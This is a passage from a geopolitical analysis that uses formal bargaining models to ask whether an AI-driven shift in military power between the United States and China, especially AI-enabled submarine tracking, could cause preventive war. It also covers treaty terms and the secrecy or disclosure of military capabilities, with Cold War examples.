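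The simplest application is preventive war. Suppose war destroys a fraction *w* of all income, and the leading state's chance of winning will rise once, by *Δ*. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition for war becomes *Δ*(1 − *w*) > *w*. When war destroys 20 per cent of income, any rise of more than 25 percentage points meets this condition, so a jump from 50 to 90 per cent would cause a war. If the same rise came in four steps of 10 points each, no step would meet the condition, because 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 is less than 0.2, and the states could adjust their settlement as they went along. If war would destroy half of income or more, no rise could be large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

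The risk of war depends heavily on how fast a capability arrives, so the disagreement over Pimpale's figure of two to five years is also a disagreement about that risk. A capability that arrives over two decades, like the gradual improvement in sonar that Sanchez describes, leaves time for many renegotiations.

A first-strike advantage has the same effect, although the shift in power comes from a decision rather than from economic or technical progress. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Suppose attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, and being attacked first lowers it by *f*. No division of the income satisfies both states if 2*f*(1 − *w*) > *w*. For example, suppose two states are evenly matched, with *w* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.15. Whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65 and expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the income. Neither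 will accept less than 0.52, but two such shares add up to 1.04, which is more than the whole income. Two states with vulnerable nuclear forces could be in this position during a crisis, even if neither was becoming stronger relative to the other.

A settlement can itself shift power. Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 were sources of military strength, so whoever gained them could demand more afterwards. Powell builds on Fearon's earlier result that such concessions need not cause war if each one changes the balance only slightly. One state takes a little at a time and always leaves its opponent just short of fighting. War can break out when a single concession changes the balance abruptly, for example by handing over a mountain pass. A jump of any size can cause war between patient states if the dissatisfied state makes the offers. If the satisfied state makes them, the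 jump has to exceed *w*/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of income that war destroys. That threshold is 25 percentage points when war destroys 20 per cent of the income.

Powell applies similar reasoning to politics within a country. Suppose a leader has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power after a settlement but a 90 per cent chance after winning a war, and that the faction out of power gets only a tenth of the country's income. With an even chance of winning and *w* = 0.2, the leader would accept peace only in return for at least about 66 per cent of what the two countries dispute, but the opponent would concede at most 60 per cent. Both countries as a whole would gain from a settlement, but the leader's domestic rivals cannot credibly promise to share the gain after taking power.

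### An example with three periods

Suppose there are three periods, each with income worth 1, and no discounting. War costs each state 0.2 once, and the winner takes all the income from then on. The lagging state's probability of winning a war is 0.5 in the first period and 0.1 from the second period on.

Fighting now gives each state 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.3. If the lagging state keeps the peace, it can get at most the entire income of 1 in the first period. A war over the remaining two units would then give it 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0, so it would have to accept any terms, and a leading state that dictates the terms would leave it nothing. The lagging state therefore attacks, because peace is worth at most 1 to it and fighting now is worth 1.3.

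Both states lose by this, because an enforceable even split would give each of them 1.5. But in the second period, the split would give the leading state only 1 of the remaining 2, and it could get 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 by fighting. The other state therefore can't trust its promise to respect the split, even if the promise is sincere today.

The result assumes that the leading state takes everything it can. It could credibly offer the lagging state more, up to 0.4 in the second period, because fighting then would bring the leading state only 1.6. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to the lagging state, slightly more than war. Powell's condition covers only cases where even this best offer is too small. It fails here because the leading state's position improves by 0.3, from 1.3 to 1.6, which is less than the bargaining surplus of 3 − 2.6 = 0.4. The condition holds if war costs each state 0.1.

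| Cost of war to each state | Lagging state's payoff from fighting now | Its payoff from peace if the leading state dictates later terms | Its payoff from peace with the best credible offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

War is certain in this example if it costs each state less than 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.5, whether war occurs depends on how harsh the lagging state expects later terms to be. Above 0.5, the lagging state would rather take the first period's income and then lose everything than fight.

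The last row is closest to a nuclear war between two states that can both retaliate. Fighting now would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5 to the lagging state, so it waits. What happens next depends on whether the leading state's advantage protects it from retaliation. If war would still cost the leading state 2, fighting in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 to it. It would rather concede everything than fight, and the terms would depend on resolve, as they did before. But if better counterforce and missile defence had cut its cost of war to 0.2, it could again secure at least 1.6 of the remaining 2, leaving the lagging state with between 0 and 0.4.

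If both states have secure retaliatory forces, an all-out preventive war is therefore unattractive today, but the lagging state could still lose its force later. Waiting would not make such a war less harmful to the lagging state, so it never gets a good moment to start one. It might suffer much less from launching a limited attack, for instance on data centres or satellites, which is the more plausible form of preventive action.

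The prospect of war restrains the lagging state because it can avoid the destruction by not attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why the risk of disaster does not restrain a race to deploy dangerous AI in the same way. If a failed system would ruin both states no matter which of them deployed it, a state gains no safety by holding back while its rival goes ahead, and a worse potential disaster does not slow the race. Fear of nuclear war could therefore deter a preventive attack and still leave both states racing towards the technology that shifts the balance of power.

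### Why good behaviour today is weak evidence

A leading state may struggle to reassure its rival by pointing to its record. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two obstacles. The first, which it calls the power shift problem, is that how a government behaves while rivals can still hurt it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they cannot. Penalties may also deter it less, because a fine or a lost contract that looks prohibitive now might seem trivial if AI brought enormous economic growth. An aggressive government could therefore act with restraint for years until it had a decisive advantage, and then use it.

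The other obstacle Patell and Guest describe, the type shift problem, arises even if the present government is sincere. Models of signalling usually assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but officials and their ambitions change. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2028 and 2032, and in 2035, midway through Pimpale's counterforce scenario, Putin will be 82 and Xi 81. A lagging state would be accepting a promise from people who may not be in office when it matters. Patell and Guest add that the lagging state may expect the worst of future leaders, because no living official has ever held as much power as they would.

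### What a treaty would cost the lagging state

Pimpale argues that a leading state would base its treaty demands on the power it expects to have rather than its current power. If its advantage grows every year, a treaty signed today must give it more than it could get by waiting and negotiating later. The terms might look shockingly harsh compared with the present gap in power, but Pimpale thinks the lagging state should almost certainly accept them, since the terms offered a few years later would be worse.

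The concessions Pimpale has in mind are mostly economic:

- access to natural resources, such as China's rare earths if China is behind, or American lithium, farmland and energy if the United States is
- access to the lagging state's market, which it would probably have protected with tariffs against cheap goods and services made with AI
- claims in space, where the leading state might demand a very unequal division of resources or ask its rival to give up colonisation altogether

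Pimpale expects resources to become more valuable once AI makes intellectual work cheap. The lagging state might find claims in space the easiest to give away because they seem abstract today, but Pimpale thinks losing them would make that state irrelevant in the long run.

The three-period example supports the first part of this argument. In one version, war now would cost each state 2, but better counterforce later cuts the leading state's cost to 0.2. If the two states would split the first period's income evenly without a treaty, the leading state can expect 0.5 now and at least 1.6 later, or 2.1 in total. It will reject any treaty that gives it less, so the lagging state can get at most 0.9 out of a total income of 3, even though the two are equally strong when they sign.

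Whether the lagging state should accept the treaty depends on the cost of war. If a war now cost 0.2, the state could get 1.3 by fighting and would refuse 0.9. If war cost 2, it would not fight. Refusing the treaty would then leave it with 0.5 now and between 0 and 0.4 later, so a guaranteed 0.9 is as good as the most it could expect from waiting. Pimpale's advice is sound under these conditions, provided that the guarantee is real.

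The timing of concessions also matters. Two treaties could each promise the lagging state a total of 0.9. Under the first, it keeps 0.5 in the first period and receives 0.2 in each of the two later periods. The leading state has no reason to break this treaty, because it gets 1.6 in the last two periods, as much as it could get by fighting. Under the second, the lagging state concedes more at the start, keeping only 0.2 in exchange for 0.35 in each later period. The leading state then gets only 1.3 in the last two periods, so it would do better to break the agreement. That could leave the lagging state with 0.2 in total, whereas it would have kept at least 0.5 by refusing to sign.

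A lagging state should therefore avoid making concessions up front in return for restraint that it cannot enforce. The leading state has less to fear from receiving concessions later, because it becomes better able to enforce them over time. Providing yearly mineral shipments or market access would suit the lagging state better than permanently transferring mines or surrendering weapons all at once, since it could end the shipments or access if the leading state broke its word. Pimpale recognises that the leading state could renege, calls this perhaps the largest obstacle to a treaty, and suggests remedies such as collateral.

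In the example, the treaty creates no gain for the two states to share, because they would avoid war with or without it. A real treaty could save both states money on arms and reduce the risk of accidental war. The more it saves, the better the terms the leading state could offer without losing by signing early.

### Reasons for the lagging state to hold out

The leading state may lose its advantage or never gain one. Pimpale says the seven-month American lead in AI could easily reverse, since slower AI progress would favour China, which has greater industrial capacity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly.

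Doubt about whether the leading state will gain its advantage reduces the share it can demand in a treaty. Suppose both states put the chance at 50 per cent and expect an even split otherwise. The leading state can then expect about 1.8 without a treaty, rather than 2.1, so a treaty could give the lagging state up to 1.2. But if the states disagree about the odds, there may be no division that both would accept. A leading state that is 90 per cent sure of its advantage would demand at least 2.04, leaving its rival at most 0.96. A lagging state that puts the chance at 50 per cent would refuse, because it expects at least 1 from waiting.

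Another objection is that concessions may help the leading state demand more later. Minerals used in its satellites and interceptors would widen the gap that made the treaty necessary, as would export earnings that fund its AI development. By Fearon's reasoning, a series of such small concessions need not lead to war, but the lagging state could gradually lose nearly everything. Military concessions are more likely to produce the abrupt change that Powell warns about. If a country with a small arsenal scrapped its mobile launchers, it might lose almost all of its retaliatory force at once.

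The lagging state can also make itself harder to disarm. It can raise its alert level, which disperses its launchers and submarines, or build more of them and more silos, which takes longer but uses familiar technology. In the example, these measures would keep the leading state's cost of war close to 2. The leading state could then no longer count on 1.6 in the later periods and would have to ask for less in a treaty.

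Pimpale expects a nuclear build-up to work only for a while. Earlier arms races ended in treaties because racing was similarly expensive for both sides. If AI makes weapons much cheaper for one side, that side gains by continuing to build. Fearon is more optimistic about the defender in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state can move its forces according to a physical random process, such as a coin toss, which no computer can predict without information it cannot get. It can also isolate its command networks or deliver nuclear weapons by means other than missiles. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not persuaded it to stop developing them.

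Fearon's examples show that a much weaker state can resist coercion today, but not that it could keep up with an opponent that designed and built new sensors several times faster. Still, a lagging state with countermeasures left to try has little reason to accept the harshest terms Pimpale describes while the gap is seven months. Pimpale does not recommend such a treaty now either, because neither the United States nor China yet has a clear lead.

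### Preventive attacks over advanced AI

Several recent analyses examine whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among five ways AGI could lead to a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths. They consider such a war especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals, which is the same commitment problem Powell describes.

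In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller treats preventive attack as the most relevant path from the AI race to war. The attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves or the people who build them, and could use anything from missiles to hacking, sabotage and assassination. Leaders would attack only if the race gave them a motive to use force and they decided that an attack was worth the likely response. Both conditions depend more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can actually do.

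Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early development, copy the results through espionage, and then adopt the technology faster than the United States. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. In the example, a state that expects to catch up would not expect its chance of winning to fall to 0.1.

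Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysed three scenarios and concluded that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They found that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This fits Powell's model if the monopolist expects its rivals to catch up, because it is then the state whose relative power will decline. Its technology may also mean that it would lose less by attacking than any other state would.

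A partial precedent dates from 1953, when the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union but expected to lose its advantage. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. The United States did not attack, but Powell cites the letter as a case in which deterrence looked too expensive to keep up.

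Evidence that the runner-up would attack is thinner. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This suggests that players find preventive war persuasive, but they are not risking their own cities. A real attacker would also face practical problems. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises the idea that rivals could restrain each other by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

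Sabotage is easier than preventive war. Pimpale estimates that a combination of cyberattacks could delay the leading state's AI development by several months, which is comparable to the current American lead. The attacks would have to come early, because disrupting AI research no longer helps once the interceptors and satellites are in place. An attacker that was discovered would also lose its access to the laboratories, so Pimpale expects intelligence services to concentrate on stealing secrets and to save sabotage for when a rival is close to a military breakthrough. In Powell's model, preventive war is attractive partly because victory settles the division of income for good. Sabotage would only delay the rival by a few months, and the attacker would then have to try again against a better-prepared opponent.

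The lagging state also has less reason to attack when it is unsure what it faces. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy them. In the example where war costs 0.2, the lagging state attacked when the shift was certain and it expected the leading state to dictate terms later. If it gives the shift only a 50 per cent chance and expects an even split otherwise, peace is worth up to 1.5 to it and war only 1.3. The leading state then needs to reassure its rival only enough to prevent an attack, and only until the balance changes again.

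Uncertainty can be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. The lagging state may also see a threat where the leading state's government has no plan. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities, shown by its Go program AlphaGo, to the power of the American state.

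## Secret capabilities and why states keep them secret

A lagging state's doubts about whether its submarines can be found are most dangerous when the other government already knows. If neither side can tell whether an AI-guided search would find them, both bargain over the same odds. But if the leading state has secretly tracked the submarines for a year, it knows that it can find them, while its rival can only guess. Fearon counts this kind of private information, here about capability, among the causes of war. Ignorance alone should not cause a war, since the two governments could tell each other what they know, unless one of them gains by misleading the other.

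### Capabilities that stop working once revealed

A hidden capability is one that loses its value once the opponent learns of it and can respond. Most weapons benefit from secrecy but don't depend on it. An army that learns about its opponent's new tank, for example, still has to fight it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast such weapons with the cyber and electronic techniques that the United States has allegedly used to stop North Korean missiles before launch. Those techniques exploit flaws in the missile systems, so they might stop working if North Korean engineers learned of the flaws and repaired them.

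Tracking submarines by sound also depends on secrecy. A navy that knows which machine's noise reveals its submarines can insulate the machine, or keep the submarines in waters where the microphones cannot detect them. AI would not change this much, because software that recognises a submarine by the hum of one pump might lose it after a repair in port. Other parts of a search depend less on secrecy. A radar satellite can still take images of whatever is below it even though everyone can see it in orbit. The leading state would mainly want to hide how well its software picks launchers out of the images, because the lagging state could use that information to learn which nets and decoys still work.

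### The lagging state's gamble

In the earlier bargaining example, a leading state without effective counterforce would accept any share of the disputed territory above 0.1, while one with effective counterforce would demand at least 0.7. Suppose the leading state's counterforce is effective only if it has a secret ability to track submarines. The lagging state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its opponent has this ability and must decide how much to concede.

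If it concedes 0.1, a leading state without tracking accepts, and the lagging state keeps 0.9. A leading state with tracking refuses and fights, and that war is worth −0.2 to the lagging state. On average, the lagging state gets

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.57,

with a 30 per cent risk of war. If it concedes 0.7, the leading state accepts whether or not it has tracking, and the lagging state keeps a safe 0.3. The gamble is worth nearly twice as much, so the lagging state takes it.

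The lagging state keeps gambling on the small concession until it puts the chance of tracking, *q*, high enough that 0.9(1 − *q*) − 0.2*q* falls below 0.3, which happens at about 55 per cent. Just under that point, it expects its offer to end in war more often than not, but the small concession is still the better bet. If it had known that the tracking existed, it would have conceded 0.7 and kept 0.3, and both states would have avoided the war.

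The lagging state gambles less when a war would hurt it more. If its loss from a war against an opponent with tracking were 5 instead of 0.4, it would stop gambling once the chance that the leading state had tracking reached about 11 per cent. At 30 per cent it would concede 0.7, even to a leading state without tracking. When the possible war is nuclear, secrecy may cause fewer wars than the first set of numbers implies, but more concessions to states without tracking.

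The example allows only one offer. Real governments can haggle, and a refusal gives the lagging state some information. But a leading state without tracking might also refuse 0.1, hoping for more, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that the leading state has tracking.

### Why an announcement is not enough

If the leading state told the lagging state about the tracking, the lagging state would have no reason to change its estimate. It knows that a state without tracking would make the same announcement, because being believed would raise that state's share from 0.1 to 0.7. Green and Long illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general hears about the Soviet Union's secret doomsday machine and dismisses it as a trick.

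Proof would be more convincing. The leading state could hand over a month of recorded positions for every submarine the lagging state had on patrol. But the lagging state would then know that its submarines were audible and could start looking for the reason. Whether proof is worthwhile depends on how likely the lagging state is to find a countermeasure before the two states reach a settlement.

Suppose both states settle in the middle of the bargaining range once they know the truth. The leading state would get 0.85 if its tracking still worked and 0.5 if the lagging state had learned to evade it. Keeping the secret and fighting is worth 0.7 to the leading state. Proving its capability is therefore better only if the chance of a countermeasure is below about 43 per cent. Above that, the leading state prefers war to a negotiation that would expose the secret, unless it can prove what it has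 without revealing how it works.

A demonstration also puts the leading state under time pressure. Once its rival starts working on a countermeasure, the leading state expects to become weaker, which gives it the motive for preventive war that Powell describes.

In International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long, who was then working for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, discussed the timing of such disclosures. In a major war, a state would use what it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a capability to make the opponent back down, but the opponent could then fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Long sees little value in this unless the state can make its political gains permanent. Disclosure is more useful in a long peacetime rivalry, because it can influence what the opponent builds.

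*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024) is more favourable to disclosure during a crisis. Drawing on a formal model built at CSIS, it suggests that revealing a new capability could replace direct military pressure, restrain a rival that is willing to run high risks, or make up for a setback in another war. This is plausible for a hypersonic missile, which still works after a rival learns about it. Long's objection is stronger for submarine tracking, because the rival could back down and then spend the following years making its submarines quieter.

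### When states choose secrecy

So far, the leading state has kept its secret because an honest announcement would not be believed and proof would take substantial resources. Some states keep quiet even when proof would take none. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) begins with a case in which a state did offer proof. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a large Confederate army surrounded Union troops at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender and would not take the enemy's word for its strength. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. Wilder decided his position was hopeless and surrendered without another battle.

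Lindsey asks why generals and diplomats often withhold such proof when they could offer it. The reason is that an informed opponent fights better. In Lindsey's model, one state can attack in a familiar way or in another way whose prospects only it knows, and its opponent has to decide which attack to prepare for.

Suppose an attacker's familiar plan succeeds 40 per cent of the time against an opponent that has prepared for something else, and its secret plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Correct preparation halves either figure. Winning is worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the attacker reveals its secret plan, the opponent prepares for it and the chance of success falls to 40 per cent. The attacker would then expect 0.3 from war, so a peace settlement that evenly splits the 0.2 saved by not fighting gives it 0.4. If the attacker keeps the plan secret and fights, it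 expects 0.7 when the opponent prepares for the wrong plan and 0.3 when the opponent prepares for the right one. Fighting is therefore better for the attacker than revealing the plan as long as the opponent guesses right less than three-quarters of the time.

Weak states have the same motive. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic plan to invade Greece, but they persuaded Germany that they might, and Germany moved troops that could have defended Sicily. Overestimating an opponent can therefore lead to war, just as underestimating one can. A state that fears too much neglects real threats while it prepares for attacks that cannot happen. For example, a lagging state that kept its submarines in port because it wrongly believed they could be tracked at sea would be keeping them at known locations.

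Secrecy can also arise when neither state has anything to hide at the outset. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that invest in their forces and then bargain, knowing they will fight if they fail to agree. In a large class of such models, both states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about how much they have invested, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

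The submarine example shows why the leading state's choice of whether to buy tracking cannot stay predictable. Suppose it can buy tracking secretly at a price of 0.2. If the lagging state were sure that its opponent had not bought it, it would concede only 0.1, and the leading state would gain by buying tracking and fighting, which is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the lagging state were sure of the purchase, it would concede 0.7, and the leading state would do better to collect that without buying tracking.

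Both states randomise between two options. The leading state buys tracking about 55 per cent of the time, which leaves the lagging state indifferent between its two offers. The lagging state concedes 0.7 two-thirds of the time and 0.1 otherwise, which leaves the leading state indifferent between buying and not buying. War breaks out when the lagging state concedes only 0.1 and the leading state has tracking, which happens in about 18 per cent of cases.

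If the lagging state could observe the purchase, it would always know how much to concede to avoid war. Lindsey notes that Meirowitz and Sartori likewise found that states stay at peace when they can reveal their forces perfectly. In the example, though, openness would not make either state better off, because the leading state would buy tracking every time and the extra spending would use up what the two saved by not fighting. A ban the lagging state could verify would save the cost of both the tracking and the wars, which gives the two states a reason to want a treaty even if they distrust each other.

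### American submarine tracking in the Cold War

In the 1960s the United States concealed how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, but in the 1980s its admirals talked about the subject in public. Most scholars had assumed that states have little reason to disclose a hidden capability, and *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) studied this case as an exception.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the US Navy used geography and physics to track Soviet submarines. Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross the Atlantic to threaten the United States. From their northern bases, they passed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy listened with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises, and it bends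 towards the layer where it is slowest. That layer could trap a submarine's noise and carry it for hundreds of miles.

SOSUS gave only a rough position. Aircraft and quiet attack submarines then searched the area, and an attack submarine might follow its target for an entire patrol. At least three times in 1970, American submarines collided with the Soviet boats they were trailing.

Washington closely guarded its ability to track Soviet submarines for two reasons. Tracking was one of the few ways to get warning that the Soviet Union might be preparing for a major war. American officials also thought that the Soviets could respond fairly easily, for example by building quieter boats. A spy ring led by John Walker, who served in the US Navy, then gave the secret to Moscow, although the American public still knew nothing. The Soviets developed missiles with much longer ranges and kept their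 submarines close to home, where other forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to find them.

By the 1980s American officials were more confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, even if it knew a great deal about how the United States found them. Successive heads of the US Navy discussed the capability openly, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain", meaning American military and industrial strength, and convince them that it was too high to climb.

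Admiral James Watkins made the most explicit statement in January 1986, when he wrote in an article on maritime strategy that American forces would attack Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war to shift the nuclear balance. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, argues that this would not have surprised Moscow. The United States had openly declared this intention before 1965. Official policy then changed, but Perse found that statements between 1970 and 1985 kept implying that the submarines would be targets. A few official documents from 1980 to 1982 denied it, but the next year's edition dropped the denial.

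Perse infers what the Soviets believed from what Americans said. This indirect evidence suggests that the intention to hunt missile submarines was much less secret than the ability to find them. A state can let its rival know its aims while hiding how well it can achieve them.

Green and Long conclude that whether a state reveals a capability depends on how unique it is and how easily the opponent could counter it. A state will keep a capability secret if it cannot replace it and the opponent could easily defeat it. It has less to lose by revealing one of several similar capabilities if a countermeasure would take years. Disclosure is harder to predict when a capability is unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter. In Long's account of submarine tracking, the main change by the 1980s was in the expected Soviet response.

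Two other cases fit the pattern. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme, in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted easily, and the United States did not publicise it. By contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures.

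The effect of the public statements about submarines is less certain. Long considers them fairly effective, but the policymaker's remark about the mountain is evidence of what Washington wanted, not of how Moscow reacted. The Soviets had also changed their submarine programme after Walker's disclosures, so it is hard to isolate the effect of what American admirals said later. The record of the tracking also has gaps. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's earlier research but expects critics to notice how often it relies on words such as "likely" and "could have".

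A state may be able to reveal that it has a capability while concealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends more generally that states show important audiences what a force can do but withhold the technical details. A leading state could occasionally publish the position of a rival's submarine without saying how it found it, but even a few positions might help the lagging state work out the method.

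A disclosure meant for one rival can reach all of them. David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to Green and Long in 2020, and Green and Long replied, in an exchange titled *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. Jensen notes that an opponent may copy a capability it learns about as well as counter it. If the United States tried to impress China by demonstrating a new way of finding submarines, Russia could make its own submarines quieter and might eventually use the method against American ones.

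Green and Long's argument implies that a state leading in AI-enabled submarine tracking would keep its capability secret at first, because it would have few other ways to find submarines at sea and the lagging state might defeat a new recognition program with small changes to its boats or their routes. The leading state would have more reason to be open if AI let it overcome each countermeasure quickly, as Pimpale expects. A state's silence about AI in submarine hunting is therefore weak evidence that the technology does not work, and a state that boasts about it might have a secure lead or be bluffing.

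### When a state does not know its own strength

All of this assumes that the leading state knows how well its capabilities work, which it may not. A government that trained its tracking system on simulated sound, for example, might have the system for years without knowing whether it would work in a war.

The situation can be fairly safe when neither state knows whether the tracking would work. If both put the chance at 50 per cent, the leading state expects a payoff of 0.4 from a war, halfway between its two possible payoffs of 0.1 and 0.7, and the lagging state expects −0.05. Any settlement that gives the leading state between 0.4 and 1 is then better than war for both.

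But the leading state has a reason to find out whether its system works. If its rival offers 0.4, the leading state can test the system in secret, accept the offer if the test fails and fight for 0.7 if it succeeds. This plan is worth 0.55 on average, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.15. Real states make such efforts. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be, according to *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026).

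Gibilisco and colleagues model this decision. One state can spend resources to test its own strength before its opponent makes its only offer. The opponent doesn't know whether the state ran a test or what the result was. The state has the strongest reason to test when it expects the smallest offer it would accept without testing, because almost any result would help it decide whether to accept. An opponent that offers this minimum therefore encourages secret testing, which can lead to war.

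In this application of the model, the lagging state makes the offer. The leading state's payoff from war depends on how well its tracking works and is equally likely to be any value between 0.2 and 0.6. War inflicts losses of 0.1 on the leading state and 0.2 on the lagging state. The only uncertainty is about who would win.

| Cost of the secret test | Share offered to the leading state | Chance that it tests | Chance of war |
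|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 88% | 34% |
| 0.045 | 0.41 | 82% | 39% |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |

War is most likely when the cost of testing is moderate. If a test costs more than 0.05, the leading state never tests, accepts 0.4, and there is no war. If a test costs very little, the lagging state assumes that the leading state knows its own strength, and offers 0.5 to reduce the risk of war. At intermediate costs, the leading state tests somewhat less often as the cost rises, but the lagging state can also offer less. A leading state whose test went well is then more likely to refuse the offer.

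Gibilisco and colleagues find that war can start in another way when the uncertainty is large compared with the costs of fighting. The lagging state may then make a low offer, which a leading state would accept if it had tested its system and found it weak. A leading state that has not tested still rates its chances as average and refuses, so a secret test can prevent a war in this situation.

In the model, more uncertainty about relative strength still makes war more likely. More uncertainty can favour peace only when it is mainly about how much a state would suffer from fighting. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's research on fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that doubts about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict at first. Conflict declined after later battles showed what the weapons could do.

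These results are a reason for caution about better military simulations. If AI made simulated rehearsals of a disarming strike convincing but still expensive, it could move a leading state from the last row of the table, where it never tests, to the row above. The table is only an illustration, and the losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than its figures of 0.1 or 0.2. With losses that high, the lagging state would offer enough to satisfy even a strong opponent.

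Secrecy makes it harder for a government to learn about its own weapons. Holmes warns that a system too secret to practise with may perform badly in war, or not work at all. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack access to the most secret programmes. Organisers ask them to trust that certain capabilities exist and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Very few officials know about all the secret capabilities on both sides, and those who do are usually senior and busy.

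Leaders therefore depend on agencies that may have their own agenda. In a preliminary draft, *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) shows how this could cause a war even if the opponent hides nothing. Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war if its tracking works well and a 50 per cent chance if it works poorly, and both sides lose 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute by fighting. The opponent knows how well the tracking works, but the state's leader has to rely on an intelligence agency. The leader can safely demand a share of 0.6. The opponent will accept a demand for 0.9 only if the tracking works well. Otherwise the demand leads to a war worth 0.4 to the state.

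An agency that values victory one and a half times as much as the leader does would prefer war to either settlement. It therefore reports good tracking whether the tracking works well or poorly, and the leader learns nothing from the report. If the leader already believed the chance of good tracking was above 40 per cent, the best choice is still to demand 0.9, which leads to war whenever the tracking works poorly. The company or military office that built a system could have a similar effect if it exaggerated the results to protect its budget.

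Davis admits that an opponent would rarely know more about a state's capabilities than the state's own leader. This is easier to imagine with AI-enabled tracking, because how well the system works depends partly on the lagging state's decoys, repairs and patrol routes, which the lagging state knows and the leading state may not. After a test against last year's submarines, the leading state might believe it can find the whole fleet even though its rival has already changed the sound that the software uses to detect them.

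## Uncertainty about willingness to fight

Even if two governments knew everything about each other's weapons, each would still have to guess how the other would use them. A president might have a workable plan to disarm a rival and refuse to order it. The rival's leaders might launch everything they had when their radars showed incoming missiles, or they might surrender. Resolve is harder to prove than capability because it can't be photographed or counted, and leaders themselves may not know what they would do.

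### A strike that would probably succeed

Suppose both states agree on the military facts. If the leading state attacked, it would have an 80 per cent chance of winning the disputed territory. If the lagging state waited for the warheads to land before responding, there would be a 5 per cent chance that at least one of its missiles would get through. If it launched on warning, that chance would be 60 per cent.

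Neither state knows the other's resolve. The leading state's president may consider a nuclear hit either five or twenty times as bad as losing the territory. The table shows what an attack would be worth to the president in each case, ignoring other losses from the war.

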